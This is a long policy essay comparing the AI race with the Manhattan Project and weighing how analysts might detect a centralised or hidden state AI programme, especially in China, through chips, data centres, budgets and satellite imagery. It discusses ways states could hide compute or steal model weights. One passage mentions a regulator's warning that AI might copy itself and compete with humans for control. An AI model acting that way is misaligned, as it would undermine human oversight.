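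Martin and Halina list other differences, some of which hold up better than others. Physicists had worked out the principles of fission before 1942, so Groves was mostly paying for engineering, whereas there is still no comparable theory of intelligence. But AI companies have found that models improve fairly predictably with more computing power and data, which gives engineers something to build towards. They also found no AI project near the cost of the bomb, which they converted to about $30 billion. The Pentagon's request for its AI Arsenal is now larger than that, before counting private investment. Their point about experts holds up better, because the war brought most of the relevant ones into one effort, while today's AI researchers work for competing companies.

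*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay by two law professors for the website Lawfare, argues that AI also lacks a finish line like the space race's Moon landing. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader in AI could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. This is a good objection to comparisons with Apollo, but a weaker one to comparisons with nuclear weapons, because nuclear competition continued for decades after the first bomb test completed the Manhattan Project's main task. Arms races in Wallace's sense also have no finish line.

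The historian Adam Tooze puts most weight on AI's origin in private companies. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) writes that "political economy" separates AI from the bomb. His essay for the *Financial Times*, which the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic, contrasts the scientists, soldiers and officials of the nuclear age with businessmen who have enormous conflicts of interest. Tooze regards the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy. AI companies first funded their expansion with their own cash and now depend increasingly on Wall Street. He also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock-market crash.

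That is good evidence against a state crash programme, but the competition could still be fast, since investors who need a return can push companies as hard as a general could. Private owners can also refuse a government's requests. Anthropic kept limits on military use of its Claude model, and The Cipher Brief reports that the resulting dispute led the Pentagon to label certain American AI companies as supply-chain risks.

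Martin and Halina accept only one likeness between AI and the Manhattan Project. They expect the makers of AI to have as little say over its use as the physicists had over the bomb. In the Franck Report, physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon, and the government used it anyway. A company that owns its model has more bargaining power than a group of salaried physicists, but the state can still punish it.

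Researchers have also published much of the knowledge behind AI. In 2017 Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The companies also release the finished product. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares company heads who decide on such releases with presidents who have sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, although the harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it. The contrast with the 1940s is less sharp for the research itself. Basic nuclear physics was public before and after the war, while Groves kept the engineering secret. Leading AI companies now do something similar. OpenAI, for example, revealed little about how it built o1, its 2024 model that worked through problems at length before answering.

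OpenAI gained very little time by keeping quiet. Competitors learned from the release of o1 that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, whereas the Soviet Union had needed four years to match the American bomb. Rivals can also train on a leading model's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They think a leader who speeds up often speeds up its followers too.

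But Arbel and Tokson also name technologies in which leads have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. In both, much of the knowledge lies in factories and with experienced workers. Since frontier AI depends on those chips, a rival may copy a method in months and still lack the data centres to use it fully. The more progress depends on computing power, the more AI resembles the atomic bomb, for which the industrial plants were a bigger obstacle than the physics.

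### Whether the two sides mean the same technology

People who expect a Manhattan Project-style race can accept nearly all of this about drones and office software. They expect the race to be over a system that could do research by itself, and such a system would shrink several of the differences. It would be something like a single product, and it would be harder to copy if a government kept it secret. It could also shorten the adoption lag by writing software for the drones and planning their tests.

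Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improving AI would give a lasting lead only if its progress were exponential. They expect diminishing returns, with chips, factories and electricity eventually limiting progress, and they think a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. They may be right about the long run, but the decisive-advantage argument needs only a large lead for a short time. They concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, and their main objection is that building it before anyone knows how to control it would be reckless. That gives states a strong reason not to race, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will.

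Scharre was describing changes in warfare that he expects over several decades, while Aschenbrenner was forecasting a system that might arrive within a few years. Scharre could therefore be right about armies even if Aschenbrenner is right about laboratories. They would disagree about what happens after such a system appears, particularly whether armed forces that now take five years or more to adopt new AI could do it in one. If armed forces could not adopt it that quickly, automated research would affect computer networks and weapons laboratories first, and most military units only years later.

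## How analysts look for a centralised or hidden AI programme

A government that believed AI would be decisive might start a crash programme and keep it secret. Outsiders would have to look for its traces. The programme would need money, chips, electricity and probably several hundred people who know how to train large models, and all of these leave records. Ordinary companies and ministries leave much the same records, so before treating a trace as evidence, an analyst has to ask how often it turns up where there is no programme.

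### Flerov and the missing articles

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In 1942 he was serving as a lieutenant when he saw some recent foreign science journals. They no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects, according to Scientific Russia's anniversary article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and that their governments had classified the research. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet bomb project, and in 1943 the authorities recalled him from the front.

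He was right, but his inference was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb* notes that he assumed there was censorship but had no proof. Physicists had started the silence themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a group that tried to restrict knowledge of chain reactions in the spring of 1939. When American physicists agreed to hold back papers in 1940, their government had still spent almost nothing on a bomb. The silence showed that scientists thought fission was dangerous, and it also concealed a state programme only later.

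According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, Soviet intelligence learned soon after the German invasion of June 1941 that Britain and the United States were starting large atomic efforts. Flerov's letter may have helped, but spies had already reported what he could only infer from the journals.

To apply the same test to AI, an analyst would track leading researchers through the affiliations on their papers, conference programmes and professional profiles. The warning signs would be well-known people leaving their jobs without a visible new employer, or several institutions going quiet on the same line of research at once. But withholding research details is now common in AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3 in 2020, whereas leading companies now withhold such details for commercial reasons.

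A halt in publishing is weaker evidence of a secret programme when companies often withhold research for commercial reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst sees a 5% chance that a rival has a secret programme, and a 90% chance that such a programme would stop researchers from publishing. If they would stop for other reasons only 5% of the time, a halt raises the chance of a programme to nearly 50%. If commercial secrecy would stop them half the time anyway, a halt raises it only to about 9%. It would be more telling if a company's best researchers disappeared from view while its public models fell behind, since commercial secrecy would not explain the poor products.

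### CSET's watchboard

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposed a much more systematic way of watching China. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described work at about 30 organisations in three areas: machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. CSET put the people, institutions and research into a database and used it to build a prototype "watchboard". The idea comes from military warning systems, in which analysts decide in advance what they would expect to see before an attack and then monitor for it. For AI, lists of indicators and Chinese keywords would help analysts spot new developments and perhaps forecast others. Hannas and colleagues wrote that the United States had no such system for foreign science and technology.

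The database gives analysts a baseline. An analyst who knows what 30 organisations normally do is more likely to notice when several of them change direction together, whereas one new institute means little by itself. The database's weakness is that it covers open institutions best, because Hannas and colleagues chose organisations partly for their published research and declared aims. They acknowledged that they might have overlooked a breakthrough in a provincial laboratory. The database also needs constant updating to include newer organisations such as DeepSeek, which did not exist until 2023.

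Counts of papers and patents measure the strength of a country's research, not how the state organises it. Patent counts are also incomplete, because applications usually become public only after about 18 months and governments can keep military ones secret. Broader scorecards also measure strength rather than organisation. The security company Recorded Future (2025) weighed China's funding, talent, computing power and model performance, and judged that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030. That helps establish who is ahead, but a country could lead or trail on every measure with or without a crash programme.

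Leaders' speeches and official plans show that a government gives AI priority. China's 2017 plan set the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, which does not imply a single product or a single person in charge. Translation can make such texts sound more specific than they are. Hannas and colleagues argue that the usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, means broadly capable AI and does not necessarily refer to human-level intelligence. Translating it as "AGI" may therefore make a general research goal look like a race to build one machine. Leaders who do have a secret programme also have reason to say less about it, as Roosevelt did.

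Evidence about who reports to whom bears most directly on the test's requirement of a single authority. Analysts piece it together from appointments, organisation charts and officials' careers. They can easily assume that a committee has the authority to give orders when it only holds meetings. One check is whether its head can cancel a project or move chips from one institution to another. Official charts may also omit the most important parts of the hierarchy when a programme is secret. Harry Truman was vice-president during the Manhattan Project but learned its details only after he became president.

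### Budgets, tenders and intelligence reports

Analysts who look at budgets add up research spending, state investment funds and local subsidies. Double counting can inflate the total, because a province may announce money it expects to receive from the central government. A fund's advertised size may also be a target its managers hope to reach over many years.

Because of secrecy, searching a budget for "artificial intelligence" can miss military work, even in a country that publishes a great deal. Reuters journalists learned of several classified American programmes that used AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers. Their report in The Japan Times (2018) found that the few public details were written in nearly impenetrable jargon in the Pentagon's budget.

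High spending on AI need not involve the state. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *AI data centers* that American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That is three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and companies are doing most of the spending.

Procurement notices are more specific. Chinese military bodies publish many of their requests for equipment, and CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* calls them "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities. Researchers can also use tenders to track restricted chips. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, includes in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) a Minzu University of China contract for a facial recognition server for a "smart classroom" project. Such a server might take attendance, or it might support surveillance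 of ethnic minorities, which is C4ADS's concern.

A tender shows what a buyer wants, which may differ from what it gets. The Decoder summarises a Bloomberg investigation of project documents for 39 planned data centres in western China, which were to use more than 115,000 banned Nvidia chips. The documents did not explain how the developers would obtain them. Tenders are also a biased sample, since buyers publish them to attract outside suppliers, and the managers of a secret project would buy through other channels. Thousands of open notices are therefore poor evidence that an army has no hidden project, though they are good evidence of how it generally buys AI.

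Intelligence agencies can fill some of these gaps with informants and intercepted messages, but they usually publish conclusions without the evidence behind them. Their record on nuclear weapons is mixed. Good Authority, a political science site, describes both exaggerated alarms and surprise discoveries since the Second World War.

### Counting chips

Very few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so chips are probably the best physical indicator of a centralised or hidden programme. Analysts estimate a country's stock from company sales, trade records and the likely output of its own factories, but smuggled chips are much harder to count.

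Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) examines smuggling to China at both the exporting and receiving ends. For the exporting end, it lists cases from indictments and press investigations, totalling almost 300,000 "H100-equivalents", meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. The researchers then had to guess what share of smuggling investigators catch. If they catch 80%, the true total is a quarter higher than the detected one, and if they catch 10%, it is ten times as high. The researchers' middle guess was 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

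On the Chinese side, analysts multiplied the estimated number of illicit sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. This resale method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the export method. The combined median was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

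Two other estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are fairly close to Epoch's, but the three are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the Center's estimate, and Epoch's resale method also borrows from it. If the Center's assumptions about sellers are wrong, all three estimates are less reliable.

Estimates of China's total computing power have a similar weakness. One ChinaTalk analyst added up imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented foreign computing, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI work would need, and got 2.8 million. The second writer admitted to a good deal of guesswork and already knew the first figure, so the agreement may partly reflect chance or anchoring.

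Even a perfect count of chips would not show who controls them. A million chips divided among a hundred competing firms would not amount to a central programme, but there might be one if an official could direct a quarter of those chips.

### Data centres from above

To find out where chips are, Epoch AI tracks large data centres. Its researchers look for candidates in permits, company documents and other public sources, then check them against satellite images taken over time. Cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat and the equipment that removes it usually stands beside the building or on the roof. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* explains that the researchers identify the type of cooler and count the units and their fans. They use this to estimate the site's power, and from that its computing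 capacity and cost. TechSpot reports that they also use land-use maps and gas turbine permits.

By September 2026 the tracker covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. It can correct false impressions of a site's size. For example, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

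Independent images are valuable because paperwork is often wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and finds inconsistencies at both. But cooling equipment visible in an image only indicates how much power a building could use, and the halls inside may be half empty. Two sites with the same power can also differ greatly in computing capacity if one uses older chips. Permit records can help, but they are easier to obtain for a site in Ohio than for one in a closed military district. The main limitation is that satellite images can't show whether a data centre is under military command or serves a commercial chatbot.

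### What 0.4% of GDP would buy

The Manhattan Project's peak share of national income can show the physical scale of a comparable effort. Epoch puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site such as Stargate Abilene, the Texas data centre that serves OpenAI, at roughly $32 billion. TechSpot's figures for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, $18 billion for 691 megawatts, give a similar price of about $26 billion a gigawatt. The table uses $32 billion and rounded 2025 GDP figures at market exchange rates. The figures for Iran and North Korea are rough, and North Korea publishes no reliable accounts. The last column is based on 130 megawatts for every 100,000 H100 chips.

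| Country | GDP | 0.4% of GDP | One-gigawatt sites | H100 chips that power could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30.5 trillion | $122 billion | 3.8 | 2.9 million |
| China | $19.5 trillion | $78 billion | 2.4 | 1.9 million |
| Russia | $2.5 trillion | $10 billion | 0.31 | 240,000 |
| Iran | $350 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.04 | 34,000 |
| North Korea | $30 billion | $0.12 billion | 0.004 | 3,000 |

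The same national effort would buy the United States about a thousand times as much compute as it would buy North Korea. According to Epoch, the American company xAI's stock of compute at the end of 2025 was comparable to the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China. If that is right, Russia would get a little over a third of what xAI had.

These are purchases for a single peak year. The whole Manhattan Project cost about 2.3 times its 1944 spending, so a full programme might be that much larger. Dictatorships can also devote far more than 0.4% of GDP to a weapon they want badly enough. Even at ten times that share, North Korea would get a site of less than 40 megawatts. Sanctions would reduce that further, because smuggled chips cost more. Cheap labour would lower the cost of the buildings, but chips account for much of the total cost and are priced on the world market.

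A poor state could therefore run a crash programme with all six features and still have no realistic chance of matching the leaders in general AI. It would do better to choose a narrow product. The programme's small size would, however, make it easier to hide.

### What a state could hide

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory asked how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. They were studying how governments might enforce an international agreement to limit AI.

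| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | If nobody tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A major industrial site | Mostly detectable |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Coolers like those of a hospital or hotel | Hard to pick out |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost impossible to pick out |

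The ten-megawatt threshold rests on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above ten megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the test included only four smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. North Korea's 0.4% would pay for about four megawatts, which is below the threshold, and a full programme at 2.3 times that amount would still be just under it.

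An H100 running at about 40% of its rated speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, and by Berg and Ho's estimates of training compute, 10,000 chips could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 (2023) in about two months. They would need more than three years to train Grok 3 (2025), which 100,000 chips could train in about four months. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could therefore support serious military research, but a programme trying to pass the leaders by training general models would need a cluster many times larger.

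#### A large cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Chip records set a looser limit. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in their data, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. A single hidden cluster of that size would require all of those chips to be in one place, which seems very unlikely.

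The builders would also have to hide the power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a navy that can build them might power 100,000 H100s without the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater cluster of this size is technically feasible under demanding conditions. Its heat would be hard to detect except in shallow or calm water, but supply and repair visits might reveal it. Underground sites are easier to maintain, and builders could disguise the digging as mining.

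Analysts looking for a hidden programme can easily mistake possibility for evidence. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, bedwards argues that a huge secure complex near Beijing, with signs of underground construction, could hide an AGI data centre. It could, but an underground command centre would have the same guards and tunnels. If an analyst treats the lack of visible chips as a sign of good concealment, no observation could count against the theory.

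The most explicit estimate of hidden compute comes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, whose *Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control and inspect AI chips. According to a passage that a reader quotes beneath the group's research agenda, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes competent American enforcement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the hidden share at 1.5% and says that it would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

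No such inspections exist today, so a state could currently hide more chips than these figures suggest. The forecasters also say their team members had different intuitions about covert projects. Using their model, they estimate that a tenfold cut in compute would make AI self-improvement about six times slower, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If that is roughly right, a state with a small hidden cluster would probably fall further behind a rival with a large cluster.

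#### Many small sites

A state could try to hide a training run by spreading it over many buildings linked through the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. The institute campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI, and easy cheating would undermine its proposal. Its conclusion also assumes a world that is already policing an AI pause. Without such policing, separate small clusters would be quite easy to hide, particularly if each worked on its own narrow task and needed no fast connection to the others.

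#### Stolen weights

A state could skip training by stealing a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The state would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's reasons for such a theft were growing (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). He pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had strong hacking abilities and that outsiders could not then try. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unpatched software flaws, which would be valuable to any spy agency.

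Without government help, it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights, according to a finding by the research organisation RAND cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The most capable cyber-espionage organisations have more than 1,000 staff, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. The victim might notice an intrusion or a large transfer of data, but satellite images would not reveal the theft. A stolen model would also soon be outdated, so the thief would match the victim for a few months at most before having to steal again or train a better one.

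#### Work inside an ordinary company

A state may find it easiest to hide an AI programme inside a business that already has a reason to own chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that High-Flyer, the Chinese trading firm from which DeepSeek later grew, had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022 and spent about $180 million on two data centres. High-Flyer used AI to trade shares, so the purchase made commercial sense. If a state had secretly paid for the same chips, the invoices, buildings and job advertisements could have looked much the same.

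Satellites and customs records would reveal such a cluster but not its purpose. Outsiders would probably need an insider to tell them that, or accounts showing more chips than the business could plausibly use. The US National Academies similarly judged that people who know about secret stores of nuclear weapons are the most likely to expose them. If a small team inside a large company ran the programme, investigators would have few such people to find.

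## China: is there a central programme for general AI?

Of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, only China has enough money and chips to make a serious attempt at passing the United States in general AI. China has also run a successful crash programme before, and its leaders often cite it. Their AI plans frequently mention seizing the lead, but analysts disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI or mainly wants useful software in its factories and hospitals.

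### The bomb programme that Chinese leaders invoke

China's effort to build nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite is usually called "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (the Chinese word *dan* covers both bombs and missiles). The Soviet Union had agreed to supply a sample atomic bomb, but it broke the promise in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960, during a famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese people. China's leaders carried on, and in 1962 they put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of a special committee of vice-premiers and ministers, who could make their ministries hand over the people and materials the weapon builders needed. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched its satellite in April 1970.

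The programme had all six features of the test, if catching up with hostile nuclear powers counts as beating a rival. It was so secret that Wang Ganchang, one of the leading physicists, dropped out of public life and worked under a false name for seventeen years.

Under what Chinese leaders call the whole-of-nation system, the state concentrates government, company and research resources on a technology it has chosen. Since 2019 they have promoted a "new" version for an economy in which private companies employ many of the best engineers. In February 2026 President Xi Jinping visited a technology park outside Beijing and said that China must make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos.

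However, Xi has not necessarily applied the idea to AGI. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" and concluded that Xi spoke about this kind of mobilisation only in the abstract. It saw no sign of a whole-of-nation effort to centralise AI resources.

### From the 2017 plan to the 15th Five-Year Plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the national AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030. In October 2018 Xi held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top couple of dozen officials. He urged scientists to look for breakthroughs in basic theory and called AI a resource for "leapfrog development", a stock phrase in Chinese politics for rapid progress that need not mean overtaking a rival in one jump. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the government's priorities in those years were narrow applications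 such as facial recognition, surveillance and self-driving cars.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The following spring, the Politburo called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which many translators render as "AGI". ChinaTalk identifies this as the first time China's top leaders used the phrase.

The Politburo held another study session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. Xi told the members to seize the initiative, strengthen basic research and build AI hardware and software that China could control on its own. He also wanted companies to lead the work and apply AI across industry.

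In August 2025 the State Council followed with its "AI+" plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its clearest numerical targets are for the use of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, whose adoption the government wants to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In the introduction to his translation *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the former American diplomat David Cowhig describes AI+ as an umbrella strategy and "not a single funding program or technology project".

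The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continued in the same direction. In its proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, the Party leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list did not include AI, for which the leadership wanted the commanding position in industrial applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that the plan made "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) a target industry. The language closest to a crash programme was therefore about the tools and materials that AI depends on, especially chips.

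### One phrase with two meanings

*Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence. *Tongyong* means "general-purpose" or "in common use", and it also appears in the Chinese names of General Motors and General Electric. Together, *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, but it can also mean software that does many different jobs, as ChatGPT already does, rather than just one, such as recognising faces.

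ChinaTalk's Skeptic looks at what happened after the Politburo used the phrase in 2023. Party newspapers often explain such announcements, and within a few months an article in *People's Daily* referred to the meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. It described systems that could handle several tasks and said even these were at an early stage. The industry ministry then offered money for "AGI" in a funding round that also covered the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Some of the projects aimed to build data centres with 1,024 AI chips. By the estimates used earlier, a centre of that size would need about a year and a half to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, even with H100s. Officials who expected to build a superhuman machine would surely have asked for more computing power.

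Others clearly mean human-level AI. In February 2025 Gao Wen, the head of the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory, wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from "weak" to "strong" AI, a term that usually means human-level intelligence. Gao once briefed Xi on AI, so leaders have probably heard the idea directly. His laboratory also benefits when the government takes the idea seriously.

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", so an analyst who counts every use as a reference to AGI will overestimate the government's interest in it. Always translating the term as "general-purpose AI" will miss some people who do believe in AGI.

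### Two readings of the same policy

The fullest case that the Chinese state is directing a pursuit of AGI is Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025). Johnson traces this pursuit from the 2017 plan through local programmes to AI+, and argues that AGI has moved from a distant research goal to an explicit aim of policy. In his view, frontier research and widespread use support each other, because use brings in money and political support and research gives the Party control of the most powerful models. He therefore rejects the idea that an emphasis on applications shows indifference to AGI.

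That last point is sound, since companies everywhere fund research by selling their current products. But Johnson infers a great deal. He calls Xi's remarks of April 2025 a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, and he treats the AI+ plan's promotion of AI agents as a form of AGI policy. By that standard, almost any ambitious AI policy would count. The terminology is also ambiguous, as his treatment of the 2017 plan shows. He quotes the plan's reference to "general artificial intelligence mathematical models", which contains the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet use that term.

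Hannas and his CSET colleagues rely more on research than on speeches. They argue that China is pursuing several routes to general intelligence, including brain-inspired AI and machines that learn by acting in the world. Outsiders who compare only large language models could therefore miss a breakthrough. This warning is useful, but China's support for several routes in many institutions does not in itself amount to a central programme.

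The sceptics see no concentrated push. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably inadequate. Brookings describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical products, though it names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) still found Chinese officials focused on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer.

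Sceptics have a stronger case about what the Chinese government has done than about what its officials believe. In 2025 China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Mint. Regulators who issue such a warning take the possibility of very powerful AI seriously, even if they do not expect it soon.

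The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Johnson writes that China's pursuit of AGI is "not a quixotic moonshot", and ChinaTalk accepts that AI is a major government priority. A state could want AGI, expect it to take decades, and meanwhile support many lines of research. The camps still disagree about how urgently the leadership wants AGI, and budgets and chips are better evidence of that than further analysis of speeches.

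### The money

After the 2017 plan, the central government launched a research "megaproject" in AI. ChinaTalk puts its cost at about $300 million, spread over dozens of small projects. Spending the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP for one year would cost China about $78 billion, or 260 times as much.

In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China announced a much larger sum, 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for the AI industry over five years. The launch brought together government ministries, the big technology companies and the heads of leading laboratories. At $28 billion a year, the package would be more than a third of that $78 billion. But it includes loans, bonds, insurance and leases as well as investments, and it covers everything from chips and robots to biomanufacturing and new materials. Unlike Groves, who did not expect DuPont to pay him back, a commercial bank expects its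 borrowers to repay, which gives it a reason to prefer safe, proven products to a gamble on AGI. The best evidence on the other side is that the bank's chairman named computing centres in China's eight designated data-centre hubs as a priority.

State-guided investment funds are another large source of money. They raise it from governments, state companies and often private investors, and buy shares in firms that fit official priorities. Economists estimate that these funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to the *New York Times* report that Enikos summarised. That is an average of less than $8 billion a year, and much of the period came before anyone was training large language models. In 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. If that money arrives, it will be enough to pay for a crash programme several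 times over, so how it is distributed will matter more than how much there is.

Chinese companies now spend on a scale ChinaTalk did not foresee in early 2025, when its Skeptic dismissed Alibaba's plan to invest $52 billion over three years as small beside American budgets. By the autumn of 2026, Rhodium Group expected 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure that year, double the 2025 figure, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. That is about 0.7% of China's GDP, well above the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% of US GDP.

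The size of the gap between Chinese and American AI investment depends on what is counted. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a Chinese think tank's estimate that big Chinese technology companies invest one-eighth as much as their American counterparts. When the researchers included other companies and the cost of training and running models, China's total rose to $220 billion, about a quarter of the American figure. Rhodium puts China's construction of AI infrastructure at 15–20% of the American level.

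The companies are also struggling to pay for their AI infrastructure. Revenue from their AI laboratories covers less than 8% of the year's infrastructure spending, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now have negative cash flows. Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks a shortage of finance will probably hold China back more than a shortage of chips in the long run. That is hard to reconcile with a crash programme. Groves at times lacked copper, skilled workers or a working diffusion barrier, but hardly ever money. If Beijing believed that the companies' models would decide the balance of power, it could pay for their data centres directly. Doing so on a large scale would be one of the clearest signs of a shift towards a crash programme.

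### Scattered chips

ChinaTalk's Skeptic estimated that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. In theory that was enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips, the size American companies were then building, but the Skeptic knew of none in China. Owners had spread the chips over many smaller clusters, many of which were partly idle. The Believer replied that export controls had kept China from getting enough good chips. The controls may have caused that shortage, but they cannot explain why the government left so many of the chips China did have scattered.

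The total has grown since. A Chinese research centre for industrial cybersecurity, citing the state news agency Xinhua, put China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, the second largest in the world. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do at the precision normally used for AI. If the official figure uses the same precision, it corresponds to about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.7 million is higher, perhaps because Chinese officials did not count smuggled and rented chips. If the government could command a quarter of the chips, it could give one project at least 400,000 H100-equivalents on either estimate.

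Local and national authorities have tried to pool computing power. The city of Beijing planned in 2023 to combine capacity from several cloud providers for companies developing large models, and it gives firms at the technology park that Xi visited free computing worth tens of millions of dollars. The national scheme, "Eastern Data, Western Compute", encourages companies to build data centres in inland provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper, and to connect them to customers on the coast. In an article of September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, was still calling for faster work on this network and on national pools of data, according to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

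A network of this kind mostly helps many customers find spare capacity. Training one frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast links for months. Beijing could use the same data centres for training, but it would first have to remove or delay the existing customers.

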